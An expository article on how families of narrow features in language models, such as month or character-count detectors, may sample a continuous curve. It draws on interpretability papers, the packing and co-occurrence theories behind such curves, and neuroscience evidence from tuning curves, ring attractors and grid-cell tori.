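# Families of Narrow Features as Samples of a Continuous Curve in Language Models

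## How many narrow features can describe one curve

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal parts to try to explain how it produces its output. They usually describe a language model in terms of features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that each represent a property of the text. Many features are narrow. For example, one is active for January and hardly at all for other months, and another is active only when a line of text has reached between 35 and 55 characters. A feature family is a set of narrow features that together cover the range of one quantity.

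In some cases the members of a family lie in order along a single smooth curve. One rule with a variable in it might then replace a long list of special cases, which would make the model much easier to describe. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten features for the position in a line of text in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a curve that underlies them. The paper uses the term "complexity tax" to make the point that a list of features can describe a model accurately and still be needlessly complicated. It is harder to say what the presence of a curve implies about the computation.

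### The parts of a language model

A program first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

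Attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head computes a "query" from the vector at the current token and a "key" from the vector at each token so far, and how well each key matches the query determines how strongly the head attends to that token. Researchers call this part of the head its QK circuit. A separate set of weights, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to and in what form it adds the copy to the current token's vector. The information a head copies from a token can therefore differ from the information that made it attend to that token.

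The rest of a layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, sets the sum to zero if it is negative, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by the result to the stream.

Some neurons stand for one recognisable thing, but others respond to several unrelated ones, so researchers often fit a dictionary to the activity instead. The commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates the activity x at a token as a sum:

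x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f(x) is the activity of that feature on this token, and b is a constant. There may be far more directions than dimensions in x, but the fitting procedure penalises sums with many terms, so only a few features are active at once. (A crosscoder does the same across several layers together.) Each feature is a straight line. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* explains that a single direction can therefore give only a partial view of a curve, and that an SAE may split the curve into many pieces whether or not the model itself does.

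### A bead on a wire

One number, the distance from one end, gives the position of a bead on a wire that curves through a room. The wire is an example of a manifold, a shape that looks like a straight line (or a flat plane, if the shape is a surface) when you examine a small enough piece of it. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because one coordinate specifies a point on it, and its embedding dimension is three, because the room has three dimensions. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of two. A language model's activation space has thousands of dimensions, though a curve in it may occupy only a handful of them.

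If the wire is the curve, the features in a family are like lamps hung along it. Each lamp brightens as the bead approaches and goes dark once the bead is some way off. A plot of one lamp's brightness against the bead's position is called that lamp's tuning curve, and it is bump-shaped. The lamps tile the wire if the stretches over which they light up overlap and together cover the whole wire. Someone who could see only the lamps could then work out the bead's position from their brightness, even when the bead was between two lamps.

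### Twelve detectors and one angle

The months of the year make this exact. Suppose that a model places them around a circle, with January at 0 degrees, February at 30 and so on to December at 330. Put one detector at each month. If θ is the current position on the circle and φ the centre of a detector, let the detector's activity be

a = m · cos(2(θ − φ)) when θ is within 45 degrees of φ, and 0 otherwise,

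where m is an overall intensity. Exactly on March (60 degrees), with m equal to 1, the March detector has activity 1 and its neighbours February and April have 0.5 each. At 70 degrees, a third of the way from March to April, the values are 0.17 for February, 0.94 for March and 0.77 for April, and the other nine detectors are at zero. Every position on the circle activates either two or three detectors.

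To get the angle back, draw an arrow from the centre of the circle towards each active month, as long as that detector's activity, and add the arrows. For the example the sum points to 69.6 degrees, and with these tuning curves the error never reaches half a degree. An exact method uses only the two strongest detectors. Let r be the activity of the later month divided by that of the earlier one. The position past the earlier month is then

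½ · arctan((2r − 1)/√3),

which for r = 0.77/0.94 gives 10 degrees, as it should. The intensity m cancels out of the ratio. So twelve numbers, most of them zero, hold the same information as one angle and one intensity.

Arithmetic on months is where a rule might come in. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave several language models prompts such as "Four months from January is", with every starting month and every offset from one to twelve, 144 in all. One way to answer is a table of 144 entries. In a neural network the table could take the form of a heuristic ensemble, a collection of narrow rules whose outputs the network adds together. The alternative is a parameterized rule, a single formula that covers every case by changing the value of a variable. Here the variable is the offset n, and the formula is a rotation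 of 30 degrees per month:

new angle = old angle + 30° × n, less any full turns.

August stands at 210 degrees. Six months add 180, which makes 390, or 30 after a full turn, and that is February.

The table and the rotation give the same 144 answers, so a perfect score does not distinguish them. The rotation also works for an offset of thirty months or a starting point in late March, and the table has no row for either. The table, however, would work just as well if the calendar ran in scrambled order. Their errors would also differ. A fault in one row of the table spoils one answer, whereas a rotation of 28 degrees per month instead of 30 would land nearest the right month for offsets up to seven and nearest a wrong one for offsets from eight to twelve, whatever the starting month.

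A heuristic ensemble can also be a rotation. For example, the table can be written as 144 links between detectors, so that for an offset of n each detector passes its activity to the one n places further round. With an offset of six, the pattern for 70 degrees produces the same three values, 0.17, 0.94 and 0.77, on August, September and October, which is the pattern for 250 degrees. The links reduce to one rule because they all follow the same pattern. If they were irregular, the circular arrangement of the inputs would not make them any shorter to describe.

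The example shows what a rule for months could be. It is no evidence that any model works this way.

### Where the idea came from

The first well-studied family of this kind came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one of its layers. Each neuron responds most to curved edges at one orientation, and its response weakens as the curve turns away from that orientation. Their tuning curves form a row of bumps, in which each neuron stops responding as another starts. The researchers also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Nobody had designed the network to detect curves. They describe all ten neurons as carrying out variants of the same algorithm, and they built a small network by hand that reimplements the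 family. This is close to a parameterized rule, with orientation as the variable.

The tuning curves, plotted around the circle, left two large gaps and some smaller ones, perhaps partly because other neurons respond to curves at two different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, fitted SAEs to the same network and found features that closely match the known curve neurons, along with new ones that fill several of the gaps. One of the two-orientation neurons split mainly into three features: a detector for each orientation and a leftover detector for both, which weakened as Gorton raised the penalty on active features. Gorton presents these as early examples and makes no systematic claim, but they suggest that how many members a family has and where its gaps fall depend partly on whether one looks at neurons or features and on how one fits the SAE.

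A network could encode an orientation without ten detectors, using a single neuron whose activity is the angle, or two neurons for its sine and cosine. Chris Olah and Josh Batson considered why a network might use many detectors instead in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They took a small network that learns to reconstruct its inputs and replaced the usual independent inputs with many features equally spaced around a circle. Each data point has a random angle θ and magnitude m, and the feature at angle φ takes the value m·cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if φ is close enough to θ and zero otherwise. The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network has to tell positions apart (ℓ = ½ gives the tuning curve of the month detectors above). Olah and Batson reported "emergent discretization", in which a continuous circle of inputs ends up represented by discrete units, and wondered whether such units are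 what researchers have meant by features all along. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the discretization at the smallest length scale might be a failure of the training procedure.

Engels and colleagues brought this work to language models, where they found circular features for weekdays and months. They also tried to define when a feature really has more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. Separate directions for each breed of dog would be an example of parts that are never active together. As they acknowledge, the definition is purely statistical and involves no experiment on how the model uses the feature.

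Their work prompted Olah to write a second note, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), on how such features fit the older view of features as directions. He argued that every point on the curve defines a ray from zero. Moving along a ray changes how intensely the feature is present, and moving between rays changes its meaning, much like changing m and θ in the months example. A curve is then something like an infinite, continuous collection of ordinary features. Olah also warned against treating whatever lies outside the first few dimensions of a tidy plot as noise, since the model may use it to keep neighbouring points distinct. He proposed that continuity distinguishes a curve from a handful of features that happen to sit in a ring, and suggested testing for it by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

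### Arrangement, continuity and use

Olah's test concerns one of three claims that are easy to confuse. The first, arrangement, is that the values of a quantity lie in order on a curve. The second, continuity, is that the points between them represent intermediate values. The third, use, is that the model computes with position on the curve, as it would if it answered questions about months by rotation.

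Researchers mostly judge the arrangement by eye. A researcher averages the model's activity over many sentences for each month, finds the few directions along which the activity varies most (principal component analysis, or PCA), and checks whether the months appear in calendar order. Twelve points in random order around a ring would fall in calendar order about once in twenty million tries, counting either direction. Seven weekdays would fall in order once in 360 tries, which is weaker evidence if the researcher has looked through hundreds of planes. Fitting a circle directly is riskier, because a linear map from a space of thousands of dimensions can send twelve points to almost any twelve positions on a plane. The fit therefore needs checking on sentences that weren't used to make it. Engels and colleagues limited this risk by fitting their circles within the top five principal components.

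Fitting a smooth curve through seven points doesn't show that the model represents a continuum, because the fitting procedure itself creates the stretches between the points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, set two further conditions. Activity between the points has to occur on some real input, and it has to affect the model's later behaviour in the way an in-between value should. The evidence on weekdays shows why both matter. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday towards its neighbours, which appears to pass Olah's test. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were small, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. They concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a ring.

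The claim that a family of narrow features samples a continuous curve is hard to test on weekdays and months, because each value has its own word and ordinary text rarely refers to anything in between. It is easier to test on a family with fewer features than values. For example, when ten features cover 150 possible character counts, most counts fall between the centres of two features, and these counts occur in ordinary text.

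The standard evidence that a model uses a curve comes from steering, which means changing the position on the curve, leaving as much else as possible unchanged, and checking whether the output changes as the proposed rule predicts. Without this test, finding a circle shows little about what the model computes. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a circle of months but got only 10 of 144 month questions right in tests by Engels and colleagues. There is good reason to expect circles that models don't use for arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and proved that this regularity is enough to produce the circle in word embeddings, which assign each word a single vector.

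A successful intervention doesn't settle which computation the model uses. If a researcher moves the point from August to September and the answer moves by a month, later layers evidently read the month from the circle, but they may not be rotating anything. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model has the circle at the word "August", but to find the month six months later it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the month question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. To support the rotation rule, a researcher would have to find the circle where the model combines the month and the offset, and show that the offset rotates it.

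A model can also use a circle of months without the circle being continuous. It could answer every month question correctly by rotating twelve separate points by exact multiples of 30 degrees, even if a position at 15 degrees, halfway between two months, had no meaning.

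## Brain recordings of tuning curves and population codes

Neuroscientists had long lists of tuned cells decades before anyone listed the features of a language model. Each cell is most active for one direction, place or number. To treat the cells on a list as representing one variable, researchers first had to recover the variable's value from many cells at once. Later, when they could record enough cells together, they looked for the curve. In flies, they have also moved the activity along the curve and watched what the fly did.

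### Eight cells and one movement

Georgopoulos (1986), working with Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner, trained rhesus monkeys to move a hand from a central button to whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. They recorded 282 cells in the arm area of the motor cortex, and 224 of them fitted one formula:

firing rate = b + k · cos(angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction)

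Here b is the baseline rate and k is how strongly direction changes the rate. For one cell both were about 17 impulses per second, so its rate ran from almost zero to about 35. This tuning is much broader than that of the month detectors. The rate varies across all directions of movement, and the researchers saw no cells that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions.

They recovered the direction by adding arrows, as in the months example, and called the sum the population vector. The length of each arrow is the difference between the cell's firing rate and its baseline. The arrow points in the cell's preferred direction, or in the opposite direction if the cell fires below its baseline.

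Take eight cells in a plane with preferred directions 45 degrees apart, each with b and k equal to 20, and a movement at 110 degrees. Rounded to whole impulses per second, the formula gives these rates:

| Preferred direction | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 13 | 28 | 39 | 38 | 27 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Rate minus baseline | −7 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 7 | −8 | −19 | −18 |

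No single cell identifies the movement. A rate of 13 from the first cell, for example, fits 110 and 250 degrees equally well. The sum of the arrows has two coordinates. The first is −28.1, found by multiplying each number in the bottom row by the cosine of that cell's preferred direction and adding the results. The second, found the same way with the sine, is 74.8. The summed arrow points to 110.6 degrees, and the error of 0.6 comes from rounding. If the cell at 90 degrees, the most active of the eight, dropped out, the estimate would move only to about 117 degrees.

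With cosine tuning and evenly spaced preferred directions, the sum points exactly in the direction of movement, apart from noise and rounding. Real cells are noisier, and their preferred directions are less evenly spaced. Across the eight targets, the population vector of the 224 cells differed from the direction of movement by 15.8 degrees on average, and vectors from random samples of 12 cells differed by about 30 degrees. When a monkey had to wait up to three seconds before moving, the vector already pointed in the direction of the coming movement.

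How well the population vector works depends on the shape of the tuning curves. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* describes cells that mostly respond to two opposite directions of motion, so their arrows largely cancel. The population vector still did better than chance on these cells, but clearly worse than more complex decoders.

Also, the researcher adds up the arrows, and the calculation doesn't show that the monkey's brain does anything similar. Later work has weakened the simple interpretation of motor cortex. According to *Biomechanics and neural control of movement, 20 years later*, each motor neuron encodes several properties of a movement at once. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* goes further and favours the view that each pattern of activity generates the next, rather than the view that cells represent direction.

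### Places, walls and numbers

Some cells elsewhere in the brain have much narrower tuning. A place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in one part of a room, and a set of place cells can together cover the whole floor. Gurnee and colleagues liken their character-count features to place cells. A head-direction cell fires when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is.

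*Representation of Geometric Borders in the Entorhinal Cortex* (Solstad et al., 2008) describes border cells, which fire when an animal is close to a wall and keep doing so when researchers stretch the enclosure or move the animal to a different room. They made up less than a tenth of the local cells. *Border cells without theta rhythmicity in the medial prefrontal cortex* reports that 52 of 69 border cells fired along a single wall. These cells are closer to a few special cases than to a set that tiles a range of distances. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* distinguishes them from boundary vector cells, which fire at a particular distance and direction from a wall. Boundary vector cells could tile a range of distances.

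Number-tuned cells differ in having curves that widen as the number grows. In monkeys, some neurons respond most to one number of dots and less strongly to nearby numbers, as *Spatial Arrangement and Set Size Influence the Coding of Non-symbolic Quantities* recounts. The widening fits Weber's law, which Piazza and Izard (2009) describe in *How Humans Count*. Under this law, how well people and animals tell two numbers apart without counting depends on the ratio between them, so 16 and 24 are about as hard to distinguish as 8 and 12.

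A logarithmic scale produces both effects. Suppose that a cell with preferred number p responds to n items with strength

exp(−(ln n − ln p)² / 2σ²),

where σ, the width, is the same for every cell. With σ at 0.344, the response falls to half when n is one and a half times p, or p divided by one and a half. A cell for 8 is then at least half active from 5.3 to 12, and a cell for 16 from 10.7 to 24, which is twice as wide. On the logarithmic scale all the bumps have the same width, so a single rule describes the family even though its members look different when plotted against the number itself.

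Piazza and Dehaene (2004), in *Tuning curves for approximate numerosity in the human intraparietal sulcus*, used brain imaging to look for this scale in people. The intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, responded selectively when the number of items on a screen changed, and the shape of the response fitted a compressed scale. Each point in such an image pools the activity of many neurons, so the tuning of single cells can only be inferred. According to *Feature-selective adaptation of numerosity perception*, most of the human evidence for number detectors is also indirect because it comes from how looking at one number distorts people's estimates of the next.

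Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found neurons that encode number without being tuned to a particular one. Their firing rose or fell as the number of items increased from 2 to 32. Roitman and colleagues suggest that these cells may provide the input to number-tuned cells. If so, a single graded quantity and a family of narrowly tuned units would be two stages of the same computation.

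### A ring and a torus

In the 1990s, theorists proposed the ring attractor as a mechanism for head-direction cells. The model arranges the cells around an abstract circle in order of preferred direction, whatever their physical order. Cells near each other on the circle excite one another and distant ones inhibit one another, so activity gathers into a single bump. As Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, such a network has a continuous family of stable states, one for each position of the bump. Signals about turning can move the bump around the circle without changing its shape.

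The theory predicts a ring in the activity of the whole population. The firing rates of N cells over a tenth of a second give the coordinates of one point in N dimensions, so half an hour of recording produces a cloud of thousands of points. A researcher can test whether the cloud has a hole, without using data on the animal's behaviour, by putting a ball around each point and enlarging all the balls together. Accidental gaps open and soon close, but the hole in a ring stays open over a wide range of radii.

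*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports a ring of this kind in mice while they foraged and during REM sleep. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes one in the postsubiculum, a cortical area that also contains head-direction cells.

Neuroscientists recorded cells in the thalamus of seven mice and fitted a closed curve to the cells' joint activity, keeping every cell whatever its tuning. They then marked off the curve in equal lengths. Position along it closely matched the direction of the mouse's head, even though the fit had not used head direction. In one mouse, position on the curve accounted for about 94% of the shared variation among the cells, compared with about 75% for the measured head direction. The curve may account for more because it tracks the mouse's own sense of direction, which can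 be slightly wrong. PCA, the usual tool for finding circles in language models, often failed to find this ring because it bends through too many dimensions. A two-dimensional PCA plot without a circle is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

The sleep recordings are the best reason to think that the ring does more than reflect where the mouse was looking. During REM sleep the mouse gets no directional signal from the outside world, yet the ring was almost unchanged, and activity moved around it in small random steps. When activity left the ring, it tended to return.

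These recordings are also evidence that the ring is continuous. Activity spread roughly evenly around it and moved by a similar amount at every angle, whereas if the ring were a handful of separate states, activity would move quickly towards those states and stay there longer. In the deeper stages of sleep the ring became a cone, in which the angle still encoded direction and the distance from the tip encoded overall firing rate. The month detectors encoded the same two quantities, angle and intensity.

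Grid cells extend the idea to a surface. A grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same group, or module, have patterns with the same spacing but shifted relative to one another. When an animal walks one full spacing along the pattern in either of two independent directions, the whole module returns to the activity it started with. The module's activity should therefore lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which has an intrinsic dimension of two.

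Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this prediction by recording 7,671 cells in three rats. They identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, and the activity of all six modules had this combination while the rats foraged in an open box. Each of these features persisted longer than any feature in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than position in the room did.

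The torus also persisted on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the hexagonal pattern of individual cells became distorted. It appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module had no torus in either stage, perhaps because the researchers had recorded only 72 of its cells. However, Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) report in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in whether the torus appears.

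### Moving the activity in a fly

A recording cannot show that an animal uses the ring. The best evidence that one does comes from fruit flies. Their heading cells send branches into a structure that is physically ring-shaped, so researchers can watch the bump through a microscope. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that the wiring between these cells also has the form of a ring attractor, whereas nobody had been able to measure the corresponding wiring in mammals. The paper mainly argues that a handful of neurons is enough to hold a continuous variable, so a small family need not mean a coarse code.

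Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used light to create a second bump at a chosen place. As the new bump grew, the old one faded away. When they switched the light off, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly around the ring. In a network where separate states simply compete, it could have vanished and reappeared somewhere distant. The experiment supports continuity, but it provides little evidence about whether flies use the bump, because moving it had no significant effect on their behaviour.

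Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, moved the bump while flies walked on a floating ball. They stimulated cells that signal turning speed to the ring, which shifted the bump as if the fly had turned. A fly trying to hold a course should then turn to cancel the apparent error. The flies generally did this, turning right after clockwise jumps of the bump and left after anticlockwise jumps, which moved the bump back by the shorter route. The bump returned to its starting point in 40% of trials.

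The direction of the turns matters because a fly that was merely startled might also turn, but not reliably the right way. Rayshubskiy and colleagues also recorded from a steering neuron two connections downstream of the heading cells and found that it often fired a burst just before the correction. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) describes three groups of cells that connect the heading system to the system for walking. Consistent with this, flies with defective heading cells cannot keep a straight course in an arbitrary direction, according to Rockefeller University's *How fruit flies control the brain's "steering wheel"*.

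Together, these experiments support a parameterized rule: the fly compares its heading with its goal and turns to reduce the difference. They resemble the steering experiments on language models, but have the advantage that the fly's corrective turn moves the bump back.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

Chung and Abbott (2021) apply the same geometric approach to biological and artificial networks, and the mathematics does carry over. But neurons are physical units that exist before any analysis, whereas SAE features depend partly on the fitting, as Gorton's results suggested. A researcher's choices still affect how many neurons get a given label. For instance, the study of prefrontal border cells classed 110 of 983 cells as border cells because they passed two statistical cut-offs. Stricter cut-offs would have left fewer, but the cells would have fired the same way.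 The proper counterpart of the thalamic recordings is therefore the model's raw activity, such as the residual stream, in which a curve can be present whatever dictionary someone later fits to it.

Many neurons also respond to combinations of variables. Gardner and colleagues initially left out grid cells that were also tuned to head direction, because these might have distorted the torus. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* describes a three-dimensional torus for such mixed cells, with head direction as the extra dimension. The choice of cells may therefore partly explain why a curve looks clean, and the choice of prompts may have the same effect in a language model.

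Low-dimensional results can also come from simple experiments. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay that defends the study of manifolds, acknowledges that behaviour in typical laboratory tasks is itself low-dimensional. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the ring and the torus. The foraging mice varied in position, speed and rate of turning as well as direction, yet the thalamic ring had only one dimension. The two-dimensional torus appeared in mice that were running on a wheel with their heads held still, a task with only one dimension. The objection applies more to research on language models. If a researcher compares only the average activity for each of the twelve months, those averages can vary in at most eleven dimensions, however complicated the model's activity is.

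The comparison is weakest on dynamics. The heading ring is an attractor because its cells act on one another repeatedly, which holds the bump together and pulls stray activity back. A transformer passes each token through a fixed series of layers. A curve could exist in its residual stream even if nothing pulls activity back onto it, so the stability of the brain's ring is not evidence that a language model's circle is stable.

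Neuroscientists still disagree about how much manifolds explain, even in brains. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* contrasts the view that manifolds are a convenient summary of correlated data with the view that they are a way to find more fundamental dynamics. The essay in The Transmitter supports the second view, citing an experiment in which monkeys controlled a device with their brain activity and the manifold limited which patterns they could produce. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, stresses that the results depend critically on the data and on whether the mathematical tools suit them. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, address the divide between researchers who explain behaviour through connections between neurons and those who explain it through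 manifolds. Researchers who have a language model's weights can inspect every connection and rerun the same input with a single change, which nobody can do with a mouse's brain.

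## Theory of why an ordered quantity forms a curve

A transformer has no feedback loop like the one that maintains the heading ring in a brain, so a curve in its residual stream needs a different explanation. Researchers have offered two main explanations, which share most of their mathematics. The first is that the model must fit many values into a few dimensions while keeping neighbouring values similar. The second is that the curve comes from regularities in the training text.

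### One line or 150 dimensions

Suppose a model has to represent a count from 1 to 150, such as the number of characters so far in a line of text. The simplest code stores the count c as a vector of length c·δ in a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues point out that noise sets a minimum for δ, the step between neighbouring counts. The vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1, a range that transformers handle badly. Transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard length before a layer reads it, which leaves mainly the direction of the vector. From the origin, a straight line of any length covers at most 180 degrees of direction, so the 149 gaps between counts average at most about 1.2 degrees each.

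A straight line also restricts what later layers can read. A neuron that reads a count from one direction can be active above or below some count, but not only between 35 and 55, because a multiple of one number plus a constant can only rise or fall. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) makes the general point that a layer can read more functions of a value through weighted sums if the curve for that value bends through more dimensions. Two quantities are also hard to compare if both lie on straight lines. An attention head can only multiply them, and the product of the character count and the line width grows steadily, with no natural threshold near the end of the line of text.

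At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The counts would be easy to tell apart, but one quantity would take up 150 dimensions. The vector for 42 would also be no more similar to the vector for 43 than to the vector for 140, so the vector for an estimate that was off by one would have no overlap with the correct vector. A better code would give nearby counts similar vectors and distant counts dissimilar ones, and would need only a few dimensions.

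### The packing argument

Gurnee and colleagues worked out what such a code looks like for points in a ring, where the calculation is simpler because there are no ends. The months can serve as the example again, since twelve points are enough to follow the derivation.

The code should give each month a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring month and 0 with every other month. These similarities form a 12-by-12 circulant matrix X, in which each row is the row above shifted one place, wrapping around at the end. Twelve vectors in twelve dimensions can match X exactly, but twelve vectors in five dimensions can't. The five-dimensional match with the smallest total squared error comes from the five eigenvectors of X with the largest eigenvalues. Multiplying an eigenvector by X only rescales it, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

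The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Take the list cos(30°·k·i), where i is the month and k is the number of complete waves in a year. Multiplying by X adds half of each neighbour's value to the value for month i:

cos(30°ki) + ½·cos(30°k(i + 1)) + ½·cos(30°k(i − 1)) = (1 + cos 30°k) · cos(30°ki).

The result is the same wave multiplied by 1 + cos(30°k). The sine behaves the same way, so each k from 1 to 5 gives a pair of eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues. (Researchers use the term "Fourier feature" for a pair of directions that encodes a value as a sine and cosine of one period.) The constant list, with k = 0, has eigenvalue 2. The pairs have eigenvalues 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.13, in order of increasing k, and the fastest wave, with k = 6, has eigenvalue 0.

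Five dimensions therefore hold the constant, the once-a-year pair and the twice-a-year pair. Between two months d apart, the similarity is now

(2 + 3.73·cos 30°d + 3·cos 60°d) / 12.

Rescaled so that each month again has a similarity of 1 with itself, the values are:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
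| Similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The similarity is negative for months three or four apart and positive again for months five or six apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", a term from signal processing. In twelve dimensions, the similarity between different months is zero because waves of all lengths cancel exactly. Without the short waves, the long ones no longer cancel, which leaves a broader peak with ripples on either side. The curve also ripples, because it goes round one circle once a year and another circle twice a year. A three-dimensional view therefore shows a ring that rises and falls twice, like the edge of a saddle. Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern when they reduced 150 dimensions to five.

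The researchers also produced a rippled curve in a simulation that doesn't use eigenvectors. 100 points, ordered in a ring, move over the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point is attracted to the six points on either side of it in the ring and repelled by all the others, and friction slows them. The points settled into a rippled curve, with two bands of ringing in their similarities. The curve bent and rang more when the researchers added dimensions or narrowed the zone of attraction. In three dimensions, it resembled the seam of a baseball. The simulation sometimes got stuck in a poor arrangement, but widening the zone and then narrowing it again usually fixed this.

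Both calculations assume that the points are ordered and that neighbouring points must be similar. They show what shape these requirements produce when the number of dimensions is limited, but they don't explain why training a language model would create the requirements.

### A curve that slides along itself

The curve made of waves would make arithmetic easy, because a single linear map moves all twelve months forward by one. This map is a five-by-five matrix that rotates the once-a-year circle by 30 degrees and the twice-a-year circle by 60 degrees, and leaves the constant unchanged. For a shift of n months, where n may be a fraction, the angles are 30n and 60n degrees. This rule adds a second circle to the parameterized rule for months.

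Gurnee and colleagues give the general reason why the curve can slide along itself. Relabelling every point as the next one leaves a circulant matrix unchanged, so the relabelling turns each pair of waves into mixtures of the same two waves. This still works in fewer dimensions as long as the reduction keeps whole pairs. Reducing to five dimensions keeps them whole, but reducing to four would split the twice-a-year pair, and the curve would no longer slide along itself.

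The curves in the simulation ripple and ring in much the same way, but generally no single matrix shifts values along them. Ripples are therefore not evidence that a model could shift a value this way. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku does approximately have such a matrix, and some attention heads use it to compare the count with the line width.

### Circles from word counts

The statistics of text offer a reason for neighbours to be alike. Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result about word embeddings, which a program learns from how often words appear near one another. The learned vectors approximately follow the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

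M = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j),

where P_ij is how often words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are how often each appears at all. The entry is 0 if the two words meet as often as chance would predict, and 0.67 if they meet twice as often.

If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, the matrix for the months is circulant, and the derivation above applies with word counts in place of intended similarities. For example, suppose the entry is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance. The eigenvalues are 2.95 for the constant, 1.98 for each once-a-year wave, 0.98 for each twice-a-year wave and less for the rest. PCA subtracts the average of the twelve vectors, which removes the constant. The two leading components are therefore a once-a-year cosine and sine with equal weight, which place the months on a circle in calendar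 order, 30 degrees apart. Adding the third component, a twice-a-year wave, bends the circle into the saddle.

Karkada and colleagues found that real counts in English Wikipedia decline with distance in a similar way, and that an exponential describes the decline well for both months and years. The sequence of years has a beginning and an end, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for it instead of a loop.

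The predicted shapes closely matched those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in activity inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, although the theory typically gets the overall size of the waves wrong. Some of the mismatches also support the theory. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years break the pattern. "May" sits off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it fits the circle when the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

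Storan, Tolias and Miolane repeated the test on a smaller sample of Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026). The average count for each interval between months accounted for 87% of the variation in the counts for individual pairs, so the symmetry is good but imperfect. After they were aligned by rotation, the predicted and actual positions in the first four components had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. The researchers also extended the theory to other symmetries. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, it predicts interlocking circles, and the learned vectors matched the prediction with a similarity of 0.98. For stars and other objects in the sky, it predicts waves on a sphere, but vectors learned from four astronomy books matched much less well, with an average similarity of 0.55.

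Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence count for every pair of months to the chance level, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order. The order came from how often the months appear near other words. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

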